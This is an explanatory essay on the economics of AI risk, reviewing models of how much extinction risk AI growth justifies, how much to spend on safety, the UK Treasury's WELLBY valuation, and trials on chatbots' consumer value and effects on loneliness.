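The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the medical argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people who are already alive. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that advanced AI could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching the AI raises life expectancy if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

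This simplest version of Bostrom's argument has the same weakness as counting output. It values the thirteenth century of a life as much as the next hundred years, just as GDP counts the millionth dollar the same as the first. Bostrom's later models discount distant years and allow time for safety research. In many of them, the best choice is to wait before launch, though usually for less than a decade.

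SB 53's definition of catastrophe counts deaths that AI causes but not deaths that AI prevents, so a regulator applying it would miss this whole argument. Jones's approach also leaves things out, because consumption and survival are its only goods. A loss of friendship, freedom or useful work would count only if it changed what people consumed or how long they lived. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that such models leave much of a good life unspecified.

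### One person standing for everyone

Jones's first model has a single kind of person, with average American consumption. Real people consume different amounts and would disagree about when to stop the AI. With γ = 2 and a 1% annual risk, someone who consumes half the average should want to run it for about 11 years, and someone who consumes twice the average should never want to switch it on. These figures assume that everyone's income grows at the same rate, which is unlikely.

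Each person can choose how much risk to take on a motorcycle, but everyone shares the same risk of extinction. Jones points out in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that poorer countries might accept more danger than rich ones, and that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to gamble. The outcome could then match the 33% in the first row of the table, even if most people's preferences are closer to the third row.

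Because Jones's model treats society as one large person, it also fails to distinguish many deaths from the death of everyone. Jones acknowledges that it equates a 10% chance of human extinction with the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse. One reason, given in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people who care about their descendants can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, but they can't offset the risk of extinction this way. Anyone who accepts this should consider Jones's limits too high.

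### Invented probabilities

Jones describes the 1% and 2% annual risks as "completely made up". The break-even point of 1.7% lies between them, so with logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none.

Newer models are more elaborate, but their numbers are no more certain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the chance of catastrophe is 75% over an 18-month period of very fast progress. That works out to about 55 times Jones's break-even rate, so under Jones's rule no plausible amount of growth would justify going ahead.

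Gan does not convert output into welfare. In one scenario, a policy that devotes more computing power to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports both figures without converting one into the other. This works well when the trade is this lopsided. If the policy cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% for the same loss, a regulator would need some way to weigh the two against each other.

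Jones's model also makes the alternative to AI look worse than it is, because incomes stop growing once the AI is turned off. Houlden (2024), in a post extending *The AI Dilemma*, assumes the economy grows at 2% a year without AI. In the case where this change matters most, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, because society has less to gain from taking the risk.

### How much to spend on safety

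Society can also try to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers what that would be worth, starting from the response to Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones reasons that similar spending could be worthwhile if the danger from AI is at least as large as Covid's. The comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and few people think that 4% was exactly the right amount.

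The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. How much to spend then depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's rule for the share of income to spend, s, is:

**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V**

Here δ is the total risk to be reduced, rather than an annual rate as before. V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of annual consumption, about 180. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

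Jones's full model produces much larger figures. In the baseline, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to his slides from August 2025. The best policy in the baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

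These percentages look much too high, even on Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person at today's income and lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The problem seems to be that the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life count for ten times too much. With both in the same units, the best spending in the baseline would be zero, because the first 1% of a year's GDP would cost $850 a person and provide about $350 worth of safety. The same mismatch inflates the 8.1% average.

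The $100,000 valuation still holds after this correction, and it can be used to test whether a safety programme is worth its cost. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP on safety, and puts that amount at more than $310 billion a year. Counting only benefits to the 340 million people in the United States, a year of such spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points, or one chance in 11,000. It is uncertain whether the spending would achieve this because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

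### Is extinction just many deaths?

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a published comment on Jones's spending paper, Judith Chevalier questions his use of the value of a statistical life. That value is estimated from small risks to individuals, such as car accidents. Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual losses, and Chevalier doubts that this matches what societies pay to avoid extinction.

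Her test case is asteroid defence. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids, and that this lowered the chance of an impact wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That amounts to about 4,000 expected lives saved, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's corresponding figure, adjusted for the ten-year wait, is $7.5 million.

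This is better evidence about government budgets than about how much people value survival. A family that buys a cheap smoke alarm hasn't shown that it would refuse to pay more. Chevalier also cites a survey in which 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

Her point about incentives is harder to answer. Preventing extinction protects everyone, whereas a country that develops a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay for preventing extinction. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, each of which may decide that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. So we can't predict what any one government or company will spend on safety, even from a correct estimate of what safety is worth to the world.

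### Without counting future generations

Some people argue for preventing extinction on the grounds that an enormous number of people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need this premise, and that it leads to unacceptable conclusions. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for a minuscule reduction in risk. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, which voters would reject. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, supports a large increase in spending without requiring such sacrifices.

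Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They then work out the benefit to the United States:

- The measures lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
- At least five-ninths of people would die in such a catastrophe, so the measures save about 181,500 American lives on average.
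- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass even if future generations are given no weight. Lives saved in other countries would add to the benefit.

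The weakest assumption is the 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment rather than an estimate from data. It implies about 30 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline, which is why Shulman and Thornley's measures pass easily while Jones's spending, with its units corrected, fails. The measures would still break even at 0.062 points. The margin is much wider for AI alone, because Shulman and Thornley expect AI safety and governance to need no more than $10 billion of the total. On their assumptions about the value of life and discounting, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by one in 65,000.

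## The UK Treasury counts life satisfaction

The UK Treasury can count losses that Jones's model leaves out, such as loneliness and anxiety. Officials can value a policy by how much it changes people's life satisfaction, at a standard £13,000 per WELLBY (one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year).

### From a survey question to a price

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a large sample of adults, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). To estimate a policy's effect, researchers compare the scores of people who experienced it with the scores of similar people who didn't, ideally in a randomised trial, rather than asking people how much the policy affected them.

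HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives the example of a policy that raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. At £13,000 per point, the benefit is £2,600 per person per year. Officials use the same value per point for rich and poor people, for equity reasons.

The Treasury reached £13,000 by averaging the results of two methods:

- **From the value of health.** The government already valued a year of life in full health, known as a quality-adjusted life year or QALY, at £70,158 in 2019 prices. The Treasury assumes that a healthy person scores 8 and that life at a score of 1 is no better than being dead. A QALY is then worth seven WELLBYs, which makes one WELLBY worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.
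- **From the effect of income.** The economist Daniel Fujiwara estimated that satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income, or about 0.02 points for each 1% rise. At average earnings of £30,673, a point is worth £30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649.

Officials still use the 2021 price, adjusted for inflation and growth in GDP per head. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, puts it at £15,920 in 2024 prices. Ministers kept the WELLBY when they revised *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, in February 2026. The manual refers officials to the 2021 guidance for the WELLBY's value. In June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance, and she announced no update, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

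One of the Treasury's examples compares the WELLBY with the older method of asking people what they would pay to avoid a harm. Researchers working for a water company estimated the harm of sewage floods from the life satisfaction scores of customers whose homes had flooded. At the Treasury's price per WELLBY, the harm came to £145,220 per property. Surveys using the older method gave £101,500. The Treasury suggests the gap may arise because the surveys described a hypothetical risk, while the satisfaction scores came from people who had lived through a flood.

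The method relies on what people have experienced, which is an advantage but also limits its use. The Treasury warns that satisfaction data are less suitable for small changes in risk, such as a slightly safer road, and for changes that have not yet happened anywhere. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI catastrophe falls into both categories. Officials therefore value risks to life separately, using the value of a prevented fatality, the British counterpart of the value of a statistical life.

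### When to end a lockdown

In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some economists used WELLBYs to value lives and livelihoods together. Layard, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *When to Release the Lockdown*, compared ending the UK lockdown on a given date with ending it a month later. Their estimates, in thousands of WELLBYs, were:

| Effect of ending the lockdown | May 1 | June 1 | July 1 |
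|---|---|---|---|
| Higher incomes | +480 | +660 | +860 |
| Less unemployment | +790 | +820 | +840 |
| Better mental health, confidence in government and schooling | +340 | +410 | +510 |
| More Covid deaths | −1,580 | −1,580 | −1,580 |
| More road deaths, commuting, emissions and air pollution | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| **Net benefit** | **−270** | **+10** | **+330** |

The deaths figure is based on the assumption that each extra month of lockdown would save about 35,000 people, who would otherwise each lose six years of life at a satisfaction of 7.5. Unemployment counts for so much because it also frightens people who still have jobs. Layard and colleagues estimate that when one person is unemployed for a year, that person loses 0.7 WELLBYs and everyone else combined loses 2.1.

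They concluded that the lockdown should end around mid-June, but called the figures "purely illustrative". The table enters carbon emissions at ten times the amount calculated in their text, but correcting this would change each total by only about 60,000.

Others who measured wellbeing were more hostile to lockdowns. Paul Frijters, the economist who coined the WELLBY, complained in *UK policy wonks following Troppo in saying the lock downs were a mistake* (Club Troppo, 2020) that Layard and colleagues had chosen assumptions that softened their message. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis Executive Summary*, the Australian economist Gigi Foster estimated that a month of lockdown across Australia would lose at least 110,495 QALYs. Three quarters of this was an immediate loss of wellbeing, and Foster simply assumed that lockdowns, rather than the pandemic itself, caused half of the decline in wellbeing.

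Analysts who used the value of a statistical life could reach the opposite verdict. Linda Thunström and colleagues (2020) modelled the US epidemic with and without social distancing, and estimated that distancing would save 1.24 million lives, worth $12.4 trillion at $10 million each, and cost $7.2 trillion in lost output. That is a net benefit of $5.2 trillion. But Founders Pledge's *Saving lives vs saving the economy* reports that estimates of the value of a statistical life range from $100,000 to $76 million, and argues for using WELLBYs instead.

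These studies covered different countries and made different forecasts, so comparing their conclusions doesn't show how much the choice of measure matters. The next table applies four valuations to Layard and colleagues' forecast for May 2020. It counts only deaths and lost output. They put the lost output at 3.7% of a year's national income, or about £81 billion. The first row uses the US Department of Transportation's $9.6 million per death, which The London Economic converts to £7.8 million.

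| Valuation | Deaths prevented by staying locked down | Output lost by staying locked down | Stay locked down through May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7.8 million per death | £273 billion | £81 billion | Yes |
| £70,158 per year of life | £15 billion | £81 billion | No |
| WELLBYs at the Treasury's £13,000 | £20 billion | £81 billion | No |
| WELLBYs, using Layard and colleagues' income effect | 1.58 million WELLBYs | 0.48 million WELLBYs | Yes |

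The last two rows use the same unit and the same deaths but lead to different conclusions. Layard and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in income adds 0.002 points of satisfaction, a tenth of Fujiwara's estimate. At average earnings, that makes a WELLBY worth about £150,000, nearly 12 times the Treasury's value. The value of income in WELLBYs therefore affects the conclusion as much as the choice between WELLBYs and the value of a statistical life.

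Neither income estimate is clearly right. The Treasury cites a separate study in which a one-off loss of about £9,000 lowered satisfaction by a point for a year, which supports the Treasury's own price for that change. But it acknowledges that its method ignores how people compare themselves with others. If people enjoy a pay rise partly because they now earn more than their neighbours, a recession that makes everyone poorer will lower satisfaction by less than the sum of individual losses would suggest. That favours using a smaller income effect to assess lockdowns and AI-driven growth.

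Layard and Oparina (2021) calculate that society should be willing to pay up to about $750,000 to save a year of life. They say that the traditional values placed on life would not have justified any of the lockdowns in Europe or the United States, although the public supported them. This fits the second row of the table but not the first row or Thunström's result. Public support is also weak evidence for the $750,000 figure, since people may have backed lockdowns out of fear or without knowing the cost.

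The measure also affects whose losses count most. *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic*, by Adler, Bradley and colleagues, uses a numerical model to show that the best policy depends on how much ethical weight each age and income group gets. A fixed sum per death values the deaths of a 90-year-old and a 20-year-old equally, while WELLBYs give more weight to people with more years left. The government says in the 2026 Green Book that its standard values for deaths and life years are not meant for emergencies, so none of the verdicts in the table would be official advice.

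### Are the steps on the scale equal?

When officials multiply every point by £13,000, they assume that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8. The Treasury states this assumption openly, but survey answers can't confirm it, because they show that a person feels better at 8 than at 7 but not how much better.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that unequal steps between scores can undermine even a simple comparison of averages. Suppose half of one group scores 5 and half scores 9, while everyone in another group scores 6. The first group has the higher average, 7 against 6. But if the true levels of wellbeing behind scores of 5, 6 and 9 were 2, 6 and 9, the first group's average would fall to 5.5 and the second group, still at 6, would be better off. A ranking holds however the scale is stretched only if one group does at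 least as well as the other at every level, from the least satisfied members to the most satisfied, and real groups often don't meet that condition.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many reversals require an implausibly uneven scale. In the example, the step from 5 to 6 has to be worth more than all three steps from 6 to 9 combined. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Kaiser and Andrew Oswald then tested the scores against behaviour. People who gave low scores to their job, partner or home were more likely to leave, and the likelihood fell in a nearly straight line as the score rose. This is good evidence that people use the numbers consistently, but it doesn't quite prove that the steps are equal, because the chance of leaving a job may not rise in proportion to unhappiness.

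The reply is more convincing about the direction of an effect than about its size. If a step at the bottom of the scale were worth twice a step near the top, unemployment would still be bad for people, but a regulator should give twice as much weight to an AI harm that fell on people who were already miserable as to the same drop among people near the top. Treating the steps as equal could then easily reverse a close ranking, but not one in which the losses differ thirtyfold.

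### Do people use the numbers alike?

Two people who are equally satisfied with their lives may give different scores, such as 7 and 8. Random differences of this kind mostly cancel out in a large sample, but systematic differences between countries or generations do not. To detect them, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) developed a method that asks people to rate things that are the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a shape. Someone who gives high numbers to everything probably does so for life satisfaction too, so the researchers use these ratings to adjust people's wellbeing scores.

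Researchers can remove part of the problem by surveying the same people over time, since a habit of giving high scores then affects each survey equally. But someone who only gives scores from 6 to 8 will still report a smaller change than someone who uses the whole scale, even if both lose the same amount of wellbeing.

The survey can also shift the answers. The Treasury warns that earlier questions on another topic can influence the satisfaction score, and that people answer differently by telephone and face to face. When the Treasury wrote its guidance, the main UK survey sampled over 300,000 adults a year, more than enough to detect the 0.05-point fall in the invented example at the start. But if the survey method changed in the same year, statisticians might mistake the effect of that change for harm from AI.

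### Adaptation and rescaling

People get used to many changes. Studies that the Treasury cites found that the effect of a promotion fades, and so does the effect of extra income once people have met their basic needs. But people don't get used to unemployment or noise, and stable relationships continue to benefit them. Appraisers therefore have to estimate both the size of an effect and how long it will last. Adaptation also raises Sen's objection about people who have learned to expect little.

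Rescaling looks the same as adaptation in the data, but people keep the extra wellbeing that adaptation removes. As life improves, they may raise their standard for a 10, so that a 7 today describes a better life than a 7 did in 1950.

Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik tried to separate the two in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025). They used old American surveys that asked people to rate their lives in the past as well as the present. Many rated the past lower than people had at the time. After correcting for this, they found that American wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. Their correction relies on memory, though, and people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was.

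### The Easterlin paradox and the worth of AI growth

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, but that decades of growth do not seem to make a country as a whole more satisfied. If satisfaction depends on relative income, growth can't make everyone more satisfied, because whenever someone moves up in rank, someone else must move down.

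Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox in 2008. Using data from more countries, they found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income between countries and, in most cases, within them over time. Easterlin replied that they had mixed long-run growth with booms and recessions, when satisfaction and income do move together. Rescaling is a third possible explanation: growth improves lives, but survey answers don't reflect it.

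Recent figures don't settle whether economic growth raises life satisfaction. Layard and Oparina report that average wellbeing worldwide did not rise between 2006–08 and 2017–19. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) shows life satisfaction in the UK moving broadly in line with GDP per head before the pandemic. Output per head has since recovered, but satisfaction has not returned to its earlier peak. However, output per head was only 0.7% higher at the end of 2025 than six years earlier, so there was hardly any growth to test the effect of.

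The dispute matters for AI policy because some economists expect AI to cause explosive growth. Layard and colleagues' estimate of the income effect implies that a tenfold rise in everyone's income would add about 0.5 points to average satisfaction. Fujiwara's implies a gain of 4.5 points, which would take the average from 7.5 to 12, an impossible result on a scale that stops at 10. Fujiwara's estimate may be sound for a pay rise, but it can't hold for explosive growth.

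Both estimates can go into Jones's rule for when to switch off a dangerous AI if we treat income and consumption as the same. On Layard and colleagues' figures, a year of life at a satisfaction level of 7.5 is worth 7.5 / 0.2 = 37.5 years of income, compared with 6 years of consumption in Jones's paper. With growth of 10% a year, the highest annual extinction risk worth accepting is about 0.27%, instead of Jones's 1.7%. Fujiwara's figure gives 7.5 / 1.96 = 3.8 years of income and a limit of 2.6%. If Easterlin is right that rising income doesn't raise life satisfaction in the long run, no extinction risk is worth taking for income alone.

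Because the scale stops at 10, it also limits how much extinction risk a gain in life satisfaction can justify. If AI raised average satisfaction from 7.5 to 10 among survivors, that would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 25%, assuming that people lived no longer than before and that death counts as 0. Longer lives would raise the limit, as they did in Jones's model. Layard and Oparina multiply average wellbeing by life expectancy, and they find that the world figure rose from 369 to 374 WELLBYs per person over the period they studied, entirely because people lived longer.

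The Treasury's formula raises the money value of a WELLBY faster than income grows, so if AI doubled GDP per head, a WELLBY would be worth about 2.5 times as much. If a company made people richer but lonelier, the financial gain would then have to be larger to offset each point of lost satisfaction.

### How bad is death on a scale from 0 to 10?

To compare deaths with dissatisfaction, an analyst has to choose a neutral point, the score at which life is no better than not living. The loss from a death is the number of years lost, multiplied by the gap between the person's satisfaction and the neutral point. For someone who would have lived another 40 years at a satisfaction of 7:

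| Neutral point | WELLBYs lost in one death | WELLBYs lost in 100 deaths | People losing half a point for a year who equal one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 28,000 | 560 |
| 1 (Treasury) | 240 | 24,000 | 480 |
| 2 | 200 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 80 | 8,000 | 160 |

Suppose a regulator can prevent either an AI-assisted attack that would kill 100 people or a chatbot design that would lower the satisfaction of 50,000 users by 0.4 points for a year. The chatbot's harm is 20,000 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point lies, because nobody dies. The attack is worse if the neutral point is 0 or 1, the two harms are equal if it is 2, and the chatbot's harm is two and a half times as large if it is 5.

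The neutral point also affects the lockdown analysis. Layard and colleagues counted a lost year as 7.5 WELLBYs, which puts the neutral point at 0, and calculated a net loss of 270,000 WELLBYs from ending the lockdown on May 1. A neutral point of 2 would turn that loss into a gain of about 110,000, while the Treasury's value of 1 would leave a small loss.

There is little evidence for any particular number. Frijters and Krekel (2022) use 2, citing work by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues, who asked people in the UK at what score they would become indifferent to living. The sample was small, and respondents found it hard to imagine the bottom of the scale. The Treasury chose 1 because far more people report a score of 2 or lower than die by suicide. That isn't a strong argument for a lower number, since people who see no value in their lives may go on living for their children's sake or because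 they hope things will improve.

A better argument against a neutral point of 5 is that it implies that anyone below it would be better off dead. According to ONS, about 5% of UK adults report a satisfaction of 4 or below, and an AI system that killed them painlessly would appear to do some good. Being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, which is how someone might reasonably describe a 5, is very different from having nothing to live for.

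Raising the neutral point also raises the money value of each point of satisfaction, because the Treasury's method starts from a fixed price for a healthy year. The lower estimate of £10,023 would become £11,693 with a neutral point of 2, and £23,386 with one of 5.

### The case for adding up satisfaction

Layard and colleagues point out that politicians choosing between lives and livelihoods are already guessing how much each matters. WELLBYs make these guesses explicit, so critics can change an assumption and see whether the answer changes, as the tables here do. They also cover fear, loneliness and loss of trust, which analyses of output or deaths leave out even though they can be among a policy's largest effects. WELLBYs are based on how people's lives turned out, whereas market prices are based on what people expected when they made a choice. This makes WELLBYs valuable for assessing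 products whose users may misjudge the long-term effects.

The most serious objection is that the total depends on a trade-off survey respondents never make. Reporting a 7 doesn't show how much satisfaction a person would give up to avoid a small risk of death. The analyst sets that exchange rate by choosing a neutral point. A regulator could ask people about the trade-off directly, but would then rely on the predictions and hypothetical choices that WELLBYs were meant to avoid.

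The objection is much weaker when no lives are at stake, because the neutral point doesn't affect a comparison of two chatbot designs, or of job losses with intrusive surveillance at work. A regulator with a fixed budget doesn't need a money value for the WELLBY either. Layard and Oparina propose funding policies in order of WELLBYs gained per dollar until the money runs out. An AI regulator could rank non-lethal harms the same way.

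## Everyday chatbots, consumer value and loneliness

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a good test of how a regulator might rank non-lethal harms, because researchers have measured both their dollar value to consumers and their effect on wellbeing. By one estimate, Americans get more than $170 billion a year of value from chatbots beyond what they pay. Yet in a 2026 experiment, regular users who gave up chatbots for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

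### What users would accept to give up chatbots

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this consumer surplus by asking US adults who use AI tools whether they would give them all up for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one of seven offers between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of users who would keep access at each price forms a demand curve, which falls as the offers rise. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve up to the top offer of $500.

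| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 months gives an annual total of a little over half a percent of US GDP. The research team has since run another survey, and Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. Individual valuations fell slightly after March, so the increase came from new users.

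The mean is about 11 times the median because a minority of users value chatbots very highly. Half would give them up for a month for less than the price of lunch, while 12% of respondents wouldn't do so even for $500. If everyone's valuation matched the median, the total would be only $16 billion. The median valuation is about $37 higher among regular users than among infrequent users, and using chatbots at work adds about $9.

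The total therefore depends heavily on the $500 cap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative because some people would demand more. A curve of the same form that reproduces their mean and median gives a mean of about $65 with a $200 cap, which would make the national total $90 billion. With a $1,000 cap, the mean is about $200 and the total would be $280 billion.

The wording of the question also affects the answer, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that compensation is the right measure here because their respondents already have access. But nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and hypothetical answers can differ from real choices. In a separate survey about paying for AI services, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median respondent would pay $8.99 a month for help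 at work but only $2 for emotional support, which suggests people value AI mainly for getting things done.

Little of the surplus appears in GDP, which counts what people pay. Three quarters of the respondents had no paid subscription, and worldwide consumer revenue at the main AI companies was only about $14 billion in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that also shows this gap, with a surplus of $97 billion for 2024 against US revenue of about $7 billion.

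GDP can capture some of the benefit of chatbots when people use them to produce more at work, but not when they use them to finish early and go home. A free chatbot can even lower GDP if it replaces a paid tutor.

Consumer surplus also misses some effects on welfare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their study is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out side effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise. Respondents also can't put a price on effects they haven't noticed, which may include loneliness.

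### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. All had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it mostly for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared.

*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using ChatGPT for 14 days and a control group of 319 to stop for one day. Giving the control group a short break made it harder for participants to guess the study's aim. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Among people in the two-week group who finished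 the study, about 81% kept to the rules.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. This small change is enough to move an average person past about 4% of the population. The two-week group also met people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more social support (by 0.10). Their working time, emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

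Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended. People in the two-week group said they were using AI less than the control group, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference.

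This is probably because people ask a chatbot for things they would otherwise ask a colleague or relative for, such as a recipe or an opinion on an idea. Participants described this directly in only 8% of the written responses, and in 42% they reported little or no change in their social lives.

The evidence for reduced loneliness is good but not strong. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the control group. By the end, 26% of the control group and 14% of the two-week group had dropped out, though adjusting for this gave similar results. The researchers designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and the effect on loneliness was smaller than that. Repeated surveys made the study precise enough to detect it, but it barely reached significance (p = 0.03), and small effects like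 this are often overestimated.

The trial's results are also hard to compare with the $172 billion because it only enrolled people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. On the demand curve described above, about a quarter of users would refuse that offer, and they account for more than four fifths of the consumer surplus. The trial therefore shows little about the people who value chatbots most.

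### What other trials found

Most other trials tested conversation with a chatbot rather than everyday help with tasks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Loneliness fell slightly on average, and so did time with other people. But every group used a chatbot, so the season or some other outside factor could explain both changes.

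UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial with better comparison groups. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Those who used Sam reported less negative mood than those who kept a journal, but no greater relief from loneliness. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that a chatbot can't give people the chance to support someone else in return.

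Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. They found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

The clearest benefits come from an app built to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an app called Flourish with 486 students, some of whom got it for six weeks while the rest were put on a waiting list. Students with the app reported more positive emotion and a greater sense of belonging, and their loneliness fell slightly more than that of students on the waiting list. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Three of the researchers have ties to the company that makes Flourish, and because the comparison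 group was on a waiting list, the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of getting support of any kind. The app also encourages users to contact other people, for example by sending a compliment, so it may reduce loneliness in the same way as a break from ChatGPT.

Chatbots might help isolated people more than they help students, who have plenty of company nearby. The trials so far don't show whether this is true. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants and finds no significant reduction in loneliness, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

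### What happens over a year

Longer studies are mostly observational. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

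*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The estimated effects through reduced in-person time were tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations. The study measured in-person time and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness could have led people to withdraw rather than the reverse.

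In an earlier survey of Character.AI users, heavy use was most strongly associated with low wellbeing among people who had few friends and used the chatbot for company, according to Stanford University (2026). Fang and colleagues also found that their heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how long to chat, so this finding is observational too.

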